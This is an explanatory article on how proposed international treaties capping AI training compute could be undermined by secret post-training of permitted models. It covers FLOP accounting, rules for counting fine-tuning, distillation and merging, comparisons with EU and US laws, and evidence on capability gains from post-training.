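# Covert post-training of permitted AI models under treaties that limit computing power

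## How AI models are trained and how a treaty could cap the computing power used

Covert post-training is undeclared further training, beyond what an international agreement allows, of an AI model that the agreement lets people keep and run. The idea comes from debates over proposed treaties that would hold back dangerous AI by capping the computing power, or "compute", used to train a model. The designs that researchers have developed most fully allow existing models to stay in use, so a state that had signed such a treaty could secretly continue training a model it already held. If a little extra training made the model much more capable, the cap would fail to hold back dangerous AI. No treaty of this kind is in force, so the debate draws on draft agreements, laboratory experiments and the practices of AI companies.

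### How developers train a model

The models at issue are mostly large language models. Each is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training a model means changing its weights.

The first and usually largest stage is pretraining. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts it slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science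 for policymakers, reports that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does nothing else reliably. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. The base model already contains much of the finished product's knowledge, but in a form that is awkward to use. All later training builds on this model. If the developer publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can do that later training.

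Fine-tuning continues training by the same method as pretraining, but on a smaller set of chosen examples. A few thousand well-written answers can teach a base model to answer questions, and a collection of radiological images can adapt a general model to radiology. In distillation, a widely used variant, a weaker model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task, so it needs no example answers to copy. The model makes many attempts, called rollouts. A person, a second model or an automatic check scores them, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Automatic checks work well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the known one or run the code. RL with automatic checks produced the "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate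 steps before they answer.

Fine-tuning and RL together make up post-training. Running the finished model to get outputs, with the weights left alone, is inference.

### Counting the computation

The unit for all of this is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Two rules of thumb give the total for a language model with *N* parameters:

- training on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP;
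- inference on *D* tokens takes about 2 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because it also has to work backwards through the network to find each parameter's share of the error, which adds about 4 more. These estimates leave out some smaller terms, including part of the work that grows with the length of the text, but they are close enough for negotiating a treaty.

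DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient example. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so 37 billion is the number to put in the formula. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That agrees with the figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives for the model. Inference takes 2 × 37 billion, or 74 billion, FLOP per token, so the model would have to process about 44 trillion tokens to use as much computation as its pretraining did. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the training formula, less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining total. The computation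 for RL is harder to estimate in advance because the model generates rollouts at the inference rate and then needs more computation to update its weights.

The speed of a chip determines how long a given number of chips needs to perform a given number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues use Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, as their reference. On assumptions they call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that rate, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 would take six and a half years on 16 chips and about four days on 10,000. Pretraining a large model within a useful time therefore requires many chips, either in one place or closely linked, and compute-based treaties depend on this.

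### What the proposed agreements would do

The proposed treaties are similar but don't follow a single design. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four set a compute cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, while the other four focus on verification and don't specify a number. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Only one, the draft by Scher and colleagues, requires owners to gather their chips into monitored facilities. That draft has nonetheless become something of a reference design. *How to Catch a GPU* bases its analysis on it, and so does *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), though Barnett is also a co-author of the draft.

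In outline, the draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would locate every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared facility open to inspection. Large data centers would stay where they are and keep their owners. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the facility that installs them.

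The draft sorts training runs into three bands by size. It leaves small runs unrestricted and bans large ones. Before a medium-sized run, the developer must hand over the code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same number of FLOP.

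The ban exempts existing models, including those whose training exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights, and they consider it infeasible to stop people from using them. Barnett adds that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and that nobody has a way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. A treaty that switched off tools businesses already depend on would also be much harder to sign. The exemption rests on a judgement that today's models are not catastrophically dangerous in themselves. However, Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that someone could modify into one, so the judgement also has to cover what further training might do.

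### Why limit compute and not ability

The literature treats training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley group behind the draft agreement and a long-standing advocate of halting work on superintelligence, says it would prefer to limit capabilities directly. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain. A developer or regulator can calculate the compute before training starts, once the model's size and the amount of data are settled.

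Outsiders can also check computing power, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the advanced ones. TSMC fabricates nearly all of the advanced logic, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the lithography machines. The purpose of a training run is much harder to see. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for verifying training rules through the chips themselves, points out that beneficial and criminal training use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can produce fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, and where international inspectors have worked for decades to tell the two apart.

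Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most rely on a training-compute threshold. Some researchers want to add model design, parameter count or data quality, but these are less suitable as limits. Design is hard to quantify, data quality has no standard measure, and parameter count, though it tends to rise with compute, is harder to monitor. National and regional laws also use training-compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses one to identify the general-purpose models that it treats as a systemic risk.

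Compute is still a rough proxy for ability. A model trained with good data and algorithms can beat one that used far more FLOP, and by one estimate that MIRI cites, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three every year. More importantly here, MIRI concedes that the relation between compute and ability, which researchers have studied fairly well for pretraining, is much less certain for post-training and inference. Scholefield and colleagues report a dispute over whether a threshold should count post-training compute at all.

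Governments are far from adopting any of this. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist yet, and events in late 2026 support their view. After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November, President Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and President Xi did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but neither this agreement nor the incident channel limits training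 compute.

### The argument that such a treaty could fail cheaply

The case against a treaty built around large pretraining runs has four premises:

1. Permitted models remain available after the treaty takes effect.
2. Post-training can make those models much more capable.
3. Post-training of that kind needs little compute.
4. Verification will miss a use of compute that small.

If all four conditions hold, a state can defeat the treaty for a small fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch.

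The first premise is the least disputed because the treaty's own drafters accept it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the same point about open-weight models, which nobody can recall or patch after release.

Evidence from the industry for the second is suggestive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. However, this finding does not separate the effect of post-training from that of extra computation, and it describes companies with very large budgets, so it does not settle what a small secret effort could achieve.

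The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3. But the fine-tuning used outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model that DeepSeek had already paid to develop. A state without such a model, or one that wanted abilities no existing model could demonstrate, might have to spend much more.

The second and third premises must also be true of the same training run, which means the run has to use little compute and make the model much more capable. Fine-tuning that uses little compute but only changes a model's tone does not harm a treaty. Neither does a powerful RL run that uses as many chips as pretraining, since inspectors would be just as likely to notice it. Evidence that a run meets one condition is easy to mistake for evidence that it meets the other.

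The fourth premise can hold if the chips are at a site inspectors don't know about, or if they are in a monitored facility but inspectors can't tell what they are being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Shavit acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing large model could cause substantial harm, but leaves small-scale training outside the framework.

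Scher and colleagues also anticipated this problem. Their draft sets a separate, lower cap on further training of models that predate the agreement, so a state that exceeded it would be violating the treaty rather than exploiting a loophole. Applied to this draft, the argument depends much more on its fourth premise, because a lower cap restrains a state only if other states can tell when it has been exceeded. If the cap is too high, a state could also make a dangerous improvement without breaking any rule.

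## What counts as post-training, and when it breaks an agreement

A cap on further training requires rules for what counts and how to add it up. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. For models that predate the agreement, all further training counts as post-training. The agreement caps this post-training at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models, and requires advance approval for any run above 10²² FLOP.

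Covert post-training includes undeclared training of a permitted model's existing weights or of new weights added to it. Most private fine-tuning doesn't qualify, because the agreement allows it. A hospital that adapts DeepSeek-V3 to its records with 10¹⁹ FLOP acts legally under the draft and need not tell anyone. A state that openly uses 10²⁴ FLOP on an old model breaks the agreement, but not covertly. Secretly pretraining a new model is a different violation.

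A run can also violate the agreement without exceeding the cap. Under the draft, 5 × 10²² FLOP of post-training is legal only with approval. Runs of that size must use training methods from an approved list, so a state that declared one method and used another would be in breach even if it had reported the FLOP correctly.

### Three ways of counting

A single-run rule applies the cap to each run separately. A cumulative rule applies it to all the post-training compute used since the agreement took effect to produce a given set of weights. A full-history rule also counts the compute used to train the base model and to generate any synthetic data (training text written by a model).

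The draft's article on training seems to limit each run separately. It covers "any training run" and "any post-training run" and contains no instruction to add runs together. The article on chips is stricter because it forbids states from splitting up a cluster to escape monitoring. An inspector could argue that a planned series of runs is one "computational process", but the inspected state could argue the opposite. The gap would be easy to close, since the draft lets the agreement's technical body propose changes to definitions.

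The choice of rule matters most for techniques at the edge of the definition. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) analysed four ways a developer could get a better model while staying below a legal threshold: fine-tuning, reuse of existing models (including distillation), model expansion and extra inference compute. The table below covers these and a few others. In distillation, the "teacher" model writes the outputs and the "student" model trains on them.

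| Case | Single-run rule counts | Cumulative rule counts | Full-history rule counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining of an old model | The new run | All runs since the agreement | Those runs and the original pretraining |
| Training an adapter, with the rest frozen | The adapter's run | That run and any earlier post-training | Those runs and the base model |
| Distillation into a new model | The student's current run | All of the student's runs | Those runs and the teacher's writing; in the broadest version, the teacher's training too |
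| Enlarging a model | The run on the enlarged model | That run and any earlier post-training | Those runs and the smaller model's pretraining |
| Merging separately trained copies | Each copy's run, separately | The sum of all the copies' runs | That sum and the shared base model, once |
| Many small runs in sequence | Each run, separately | The sum of the runs | That sum, the base model and synthetic data |
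| Better software or longer thinking time | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone trains on the outputs |

### The hard cases

The draft limits training according to the model's age, not the training method, so continued pretraining of an old model falls under the same limit as any other training of that model. Continued pretraining uses the same method as pretraining, often on the same kind of text, so a limit based on method would allow an old model ten times as much of it as of any other kind of training.

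An adapter is a small set of new weights that a developer attaches to a model and trains while leaving the original weights frozen. It often has less than 1% as many weights as the model itself. The definition above includes added weights because a ban on changes to the original weights alone would not cover adapters. Training an adapter takes more compute than its size suggests, because every example still has to pass through the whole model and the error signal has to travel back through it. The developer skips only the calculation of adjustments to the frozen weights, which is about a third of the total work. The formula therefore becomes roughly 4 × *N* × *D* instead of 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is still the size of the whole model. For DeepSeek-V3 and 100 million tokens, that is 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP instead of 2.2 × 10¹⁹. Inspectors who put only the adapter's own weights into the formula would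 underestimate the run's compute by a factor of 100 or more.

Model expansion copies a trained model's weights into part of a larger network and then trains the result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger network from scratch. The draft leaves open whether the enlarged network is an old model, with a limit of 10²³ FLOP, or a new one, with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Treating it as old fits the purpose of the lower limit better, because the network starts with what the permitted model had learned.

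Merging is harder to cover with a rule that caps each training run separately. Developers can fine-tune several copies of a model and then average their weights. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the averaging takes a few trillion FLOP, which is negligible next to any training run. Four copies that each received 4 × 10²² FLOP of training would all be under the cap, but the merged model would have received 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training in total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, take the cumulative view that a developer who combines weights must include the compute used to train each set.

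This kind of counting requires a record of where weights came from. The total has to be kept for each set of weights, not for each owner, since thousands of unconnected people modify copies of the same open model. Pistillo and Villalobos report that at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. One person's fine-tuning shouldn't count against another's allowance unless someone merges the two copies.

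Better prompts, added tools and longer thinking time do not change the weights, so they are not post-training. Pistillo and Villalobos still consider extra inference compute a loophole, and propose converting it into an equivalent amount of training compute. By their conversion, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gets a thousand times the usual compute for each request would count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. This would work badly in a treaty because the same weights would be legal for one request and illegal for the next, which would undermine the exemption for existing models.

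Inference becomes part of training when someone uses the outputs to change a model's weights. Reinforcement learning rollouts are inference, but they happen inside the training run, so every rule should count them. If a model writes the same text a week before a fine-tuning run, only a rule that covers synthetic data will count that computation. The computation and its use are the same in both cases, which is a good reason to include synthetic data in whatever rule the parties choose.

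### Twenty small runs

Suppose a state fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 twenty times, starting each run from the previous run's weights. Each run takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train on about 27 billion tokens. The state generates the training text with DeepSeek-V3 and keeps one token in ten. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it (2*N* FLOP against 6*N*, where *N* is the number of active parameters), so generating ten tokens for each one kept takes 10/3 as much compute as the training, or 2 × 10²² FLOP per run.

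| Rule | Compute counted after twenty runs | Result under the draft's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for each run | All twenty runs are legal without approval |
| Cumulative | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | The state needs approval from the second run and exceeds the cap on the seventeenth |
| Full-history | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | The model is over the cap before the first run |

The full-history rule is unusable as it stands because it would forbid even a trivial correction to DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the draft allows for any new model. The obvious fix is to subtract the exempt pretraining but still count the synthetic data. That leaves 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The state then needs approval for its first run and exceeds the cap on its fourth. Depending on the rule, the same activity breaks the agreement on the fourth run, on the seventeenth or never.

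Under a cumulative rule, a company that updates an old model every month will eventually use up its allowance, even if no update made the model noticeably more capable. The draft already lets its technical body grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and a cumulative version would have to rely on those exceptions more.

### Distillation

Distillation counts as post-training in some cases but not others, depending on the student model's starting weights. If the student is already a permitted model, training it on another model's outputs is ordinary fine-tuning, and the 10²³ FLOP cap applies. If the student starts from random weights, it is a new model with a limit ten times as high, even though much of its ability may come from the other model.

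The bigger difficulty is how much of the teacher's compute to count. Take a new student with 7 billion parameters that trains on 100 million tokens written by DeepSeek-V3:

- training the student takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP;
- writing the text takes 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP;
- pretraining the teacher took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Including the teacher's pretraining makes the total nearly 300,000 times as large as the compute used to write the text and train the student. It would also put the student over the limit for new models, even though the run is small enough for a hobbyist. Leaving out the teacher's pretraining can make the total misleadingly low, because the student may have acquired abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch.

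Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies for domestic law. A regulator could cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold, or could lower the threshold for students by about a factor of ten, their upper estimate of the compute saved. Both remedies require the regulator to know that the teacher exists, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that a developer might never release it. In a treaty, the first remedy would also cover many harmless students, because so many permitted models are above the cap.

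The European Commission's guidelines take a middle course. A developer who trains on private synthetic data must count the compute that generated it, including the compute spent on discarded samples. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps 10, all 100 count. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. The compute that trained the teacher model is also exempt. For a treaty, too, this seems more workable than tracing all synthetic data back to its source. The web already contains a lot of AI-written text, so tracing it all would give almost every new model an enormous and unverifiable compute total.

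New York's RAISE Act originally covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed that clause. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

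### How existing laws treat modified models

These laws serve a different purpose from a treaty. Their thresholds determine who must test models, report incidents and publish documents, and crossing one is legal. But legislators have also had to decide how to treat fine-tuning, and they have chosen different rules.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, in one run or in total. They started from a study of how a model's prediction error falls as pretraining grows. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so they looked for an improvement of 2%, which takes 14.4% more compute. The 15% figure is one of the few derived from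 data, but it is a poor guide for a treaty because it is based on general improvement in predicting text, and a treaty may be concerned with just one dangerous ability. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves note cases in which much less fine-tuning sharply raised performance on particular tasks.

California's Senate Bill 1047 counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵. A developer could have started with a model just below the 10²⁶ threshold and fine-tuned it past that threshold without being covered. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and closes that gap by including in the 10²⁶ total both the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).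 New York's amended act follows the same approach.

However, SB 53 imposes its duties only on a "frontier developer", someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model. Suppose that one company releases a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and another adds 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The result is a frontier model on a natural reading of the law, but the second company is not a frontier developer. This sensibly spares small firms, but a treaty with the same test would miss almost all covert post-training, because a state that starts from someone else's model does only the last part of the training, which takes the least compute. The definitions may change. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page repeats them unaltered but invited comments until June 2026, and the department must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January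 2027.

The European Union also treats the original developer differently from other companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, the original developer's later training is part of the same model, and all of it counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider, with duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If that company can't determine or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. The guidelines give no rule for a chain of companies that each add a little less than a third.

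The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach this level and describes the test as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* explains that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without taking on a provider's obligations. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

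For DeepSeek-V3, the one-third test allows up to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of modification, and the 15% proposal allows up to 5 × 10²³. The draft treaty's cap of 10²³ FLOP is 3% of the model's original training compute. The twenty small runs, which total 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training, would break the treaty if its cap were cumulative, but they would use far too little compute to make the state a provider under European law.

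The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally, since the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. In a treaty, this would give the most capable permitted models the largest allowance. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold of one third is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly thirty times what the draft would allow for training a new model. The Commission also accepts estimates of training compute with a 30% margin of error. That is precise enough to decide who must file documents, but under a hard cap of 10²³ FLOP, a run that a state declared in good faith at 9 × 10²² FLOP could be a violation.

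## How much capability post-training adds for its compute

The argument that covert post-training could undermine a treaty holds only if post-training adds a lot of capability for little compute. Testing this requires comparing gains in benchmark scores with the FLOP used, and the two don't convert easily. A gain of ten percentage points on a school maths test is a different amount of progress from the same gain on a doctoral-level science test, and neither corresponds to an obvious amount of compute.

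### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match the improvement that the technique gives. Finding it takes four steps:

1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its performance.
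2. Apply the technique and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate *C*′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

If the answer is 5, the technique helped as much on that benchmark as five times the training compute would have. The third step is hard because almost nobody trains a second, larger model just for comparison. Davidson and colleagues used published results and ran no experiments of their own. In most cases they looked for a larger model that the improved one beat, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain.

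Take Toolformer, a language model from 2023 that learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Its developers started from GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters that other researchers had pretrained with about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Toolformer is therefore a small example of what worries critics of compute treaties: one group improving a base model that another group paid for. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in all:

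6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (2.62 × 10⁸) ≈ 9.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

That is about 0.06% of GPT-J's pretraining compute, and less than a ten-thousandth of the 10²³ FLOP that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for post-training. Toolformer nonetheless beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and dates. GPT-3's pretraining took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain was at least

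(3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 21.

This large gain for little compute applies only to those benchmarks. On question answering, Davidson and colleagues could establish a gain of only 7, and on translation they found no significant improvement, although Toolformer could use a translation system. Some of the advantage in maths came from Toolformer's calculator, which GPT-3 did not have. GPT-3 was also inefficient by later standards because it had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. A more efficient model would have needed less compute to match Toolformer, which would lower the ratio.

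### The early estimates

Davidson and colleagues reviewed fourteen techniques and found that most had a gain above 5 and many above 20, usually for less than 1% of the pretraining compute. Several of the techniques, such as better prompts, leave the weights alone and so aren't post-training in the treaty's sense. These are some of the estimates for techniques that do involve training:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training compute, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use afterwards |
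|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching GPT-3 to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training a model to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions; more than 130 on some other language tests; none on many | 0.31% | Unchanged |
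| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science and engineering; more than 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |

A base model often ignores instructions, so a small model with a little training in following them will outperform a much larger one without it. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 therefore doesn't mean that it knew as much as a model trained with 3,900 times its compute. The gain is largest when the starting model's failures are easy to fix, and most models that a treaty would permit have already had such failures fixed.

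The broader gains in the table are closer to 5 or 10, and they take more compute. If the same shares of pretraining compute applied to DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, training on another model's explanations would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the draft's cap but well above the 10²² FLOP at which a developer needs approval. Fine-tuning on scientific text would take 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP and exceed the cap. The shares may well differ for a model of that size. Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in any single estimate, and they leave open how the gains change with scale and how far the gains from several techniques add up.

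### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

Later evidence covers a much wider range of abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1. Less than four weeks after releasing it, DeepSeek released R1, which it made by using reinforcement learning (RL) to teach the same base model to reason at length before answering. R1 scores 139.7, and the two models' 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. Among leading models without this kind of reasoning, scores took about a year to rise by 6.6 points. V3 had also had some post-training before its release, so the 6.6 points are the difference between lighter and heavier post-training.

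Epoch AI's scores for Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a rough way to convert R1's improvement over V3 into compute. Meta trained the three sizes on about the same amount of text, so their compute is proportional to their parameters. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters took nearly nine times the compute and added 10.1 points, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion took nearly six times the compute and added only 3.5. If scores kept rising with compute at the faster of these rates, R1's improvement would be equivalent to multiplying V3's pretraining compute by about 4. At the slower rate, the multiple would be about 28. The slower rate is probably the better guide because DeepSeek-V3 is closer in ability to the largest Llama, but the uncertainty in each Llama score is wider than the 3.5-point gap used to calculate that rate.

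These scores show how large the improvement was, but not how much compute it took. To stay within the draft's cap of 10²³ FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to achieve it with at most 3% of the compute it spent on pretraining V3. That is still enough for a lot of RL, since 10²³ FLOP covers generating and training on about 340 billion tokens of rollouts.

The allowance is cheap for a government. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of commercial runs by assuming that an hour on an H800, a Chinese-market version of Nvidia's H100, costs $1.50 to $3. They assume that RL, which uses chips inefficiently, runs at 1 to 20% of the chip's top speed. On those figures, 10²³ FLOP of RL costs about $200,000 to $8 million.

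However, the relevant gain for a treaty is the one still available after it takes effect. DeepSeek published R1's weights too, so a state that kept the existing open models would already have R1's 6.6-point gain legally. Secret training would have to improve on R1 or its successors, which already include the easiest improvements.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3

For OpenAI's models, pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is a more direct measure of what pretraining contributed. It measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.90 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 41%, on a geometric average.

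In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses since GPT-3.5. His accompanying essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should use loss to set common limits on progress (Pachocki 2026). Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on RL, so a limit on loss would miss what RL adds (Kaplan 2026).

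Kaplan's evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the numbers, which the table sets beside Epoch AI's own scores:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
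| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

o3 scores 18 points higher than GPT-4o on one index and 22 points higher on the other, though their base models predict text almost equally well. GPT-4.5 has the best base model of the four OpenAI models but scores below o1, which has a weaker base model and much more training in reasoning. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. According to Faisal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

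Post-training can add a great deal of ability, but the evidence that it does so with little compute is much weaker for o1 and o3. OpenAI's announcement of o3 gives no absolute figure for compute but describes another tenfold increase in both RL compute and thinking time. On Anthropic's index, the step from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points and the step from o1 to o3 added 6.5. If o1's RL had used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, o3's would have used about 10%; if o1's share had been 10%, o3's RL would have used about as much compute as pretraining. A state with a fixed compute allowance could take the early steps on this path but would then run out of compute.

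Equal loss doesn't prove that two base models are equally good. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured its losses on a fixed set of its own code, which OpenAI concedes is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a worry that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. But only a large error in the losses could explain away 18 points, and results from the Claude models support the same conclusion.

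Pachocki and Kaplan also disagree less than their proposals suggest. Pachocki regards most other techniques as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces, while Kaplan treats loss as a lower bound on what a model can do. On both views, what post-training delivers depends partly on the base model. (Whether it creates abilities or brings out existing ones is a separate question.)

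### Progress with the base model held fixed

Post-training seems to have driven most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, but pretraining has since become important again. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. Cotra and colleagues calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A state limited to old base models would miss the recent progress from pretraining.

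The most relevant estimate of how much would be left comes from open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and measured their base models' loss, which reflects how well they predict text. Ivanov then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall.

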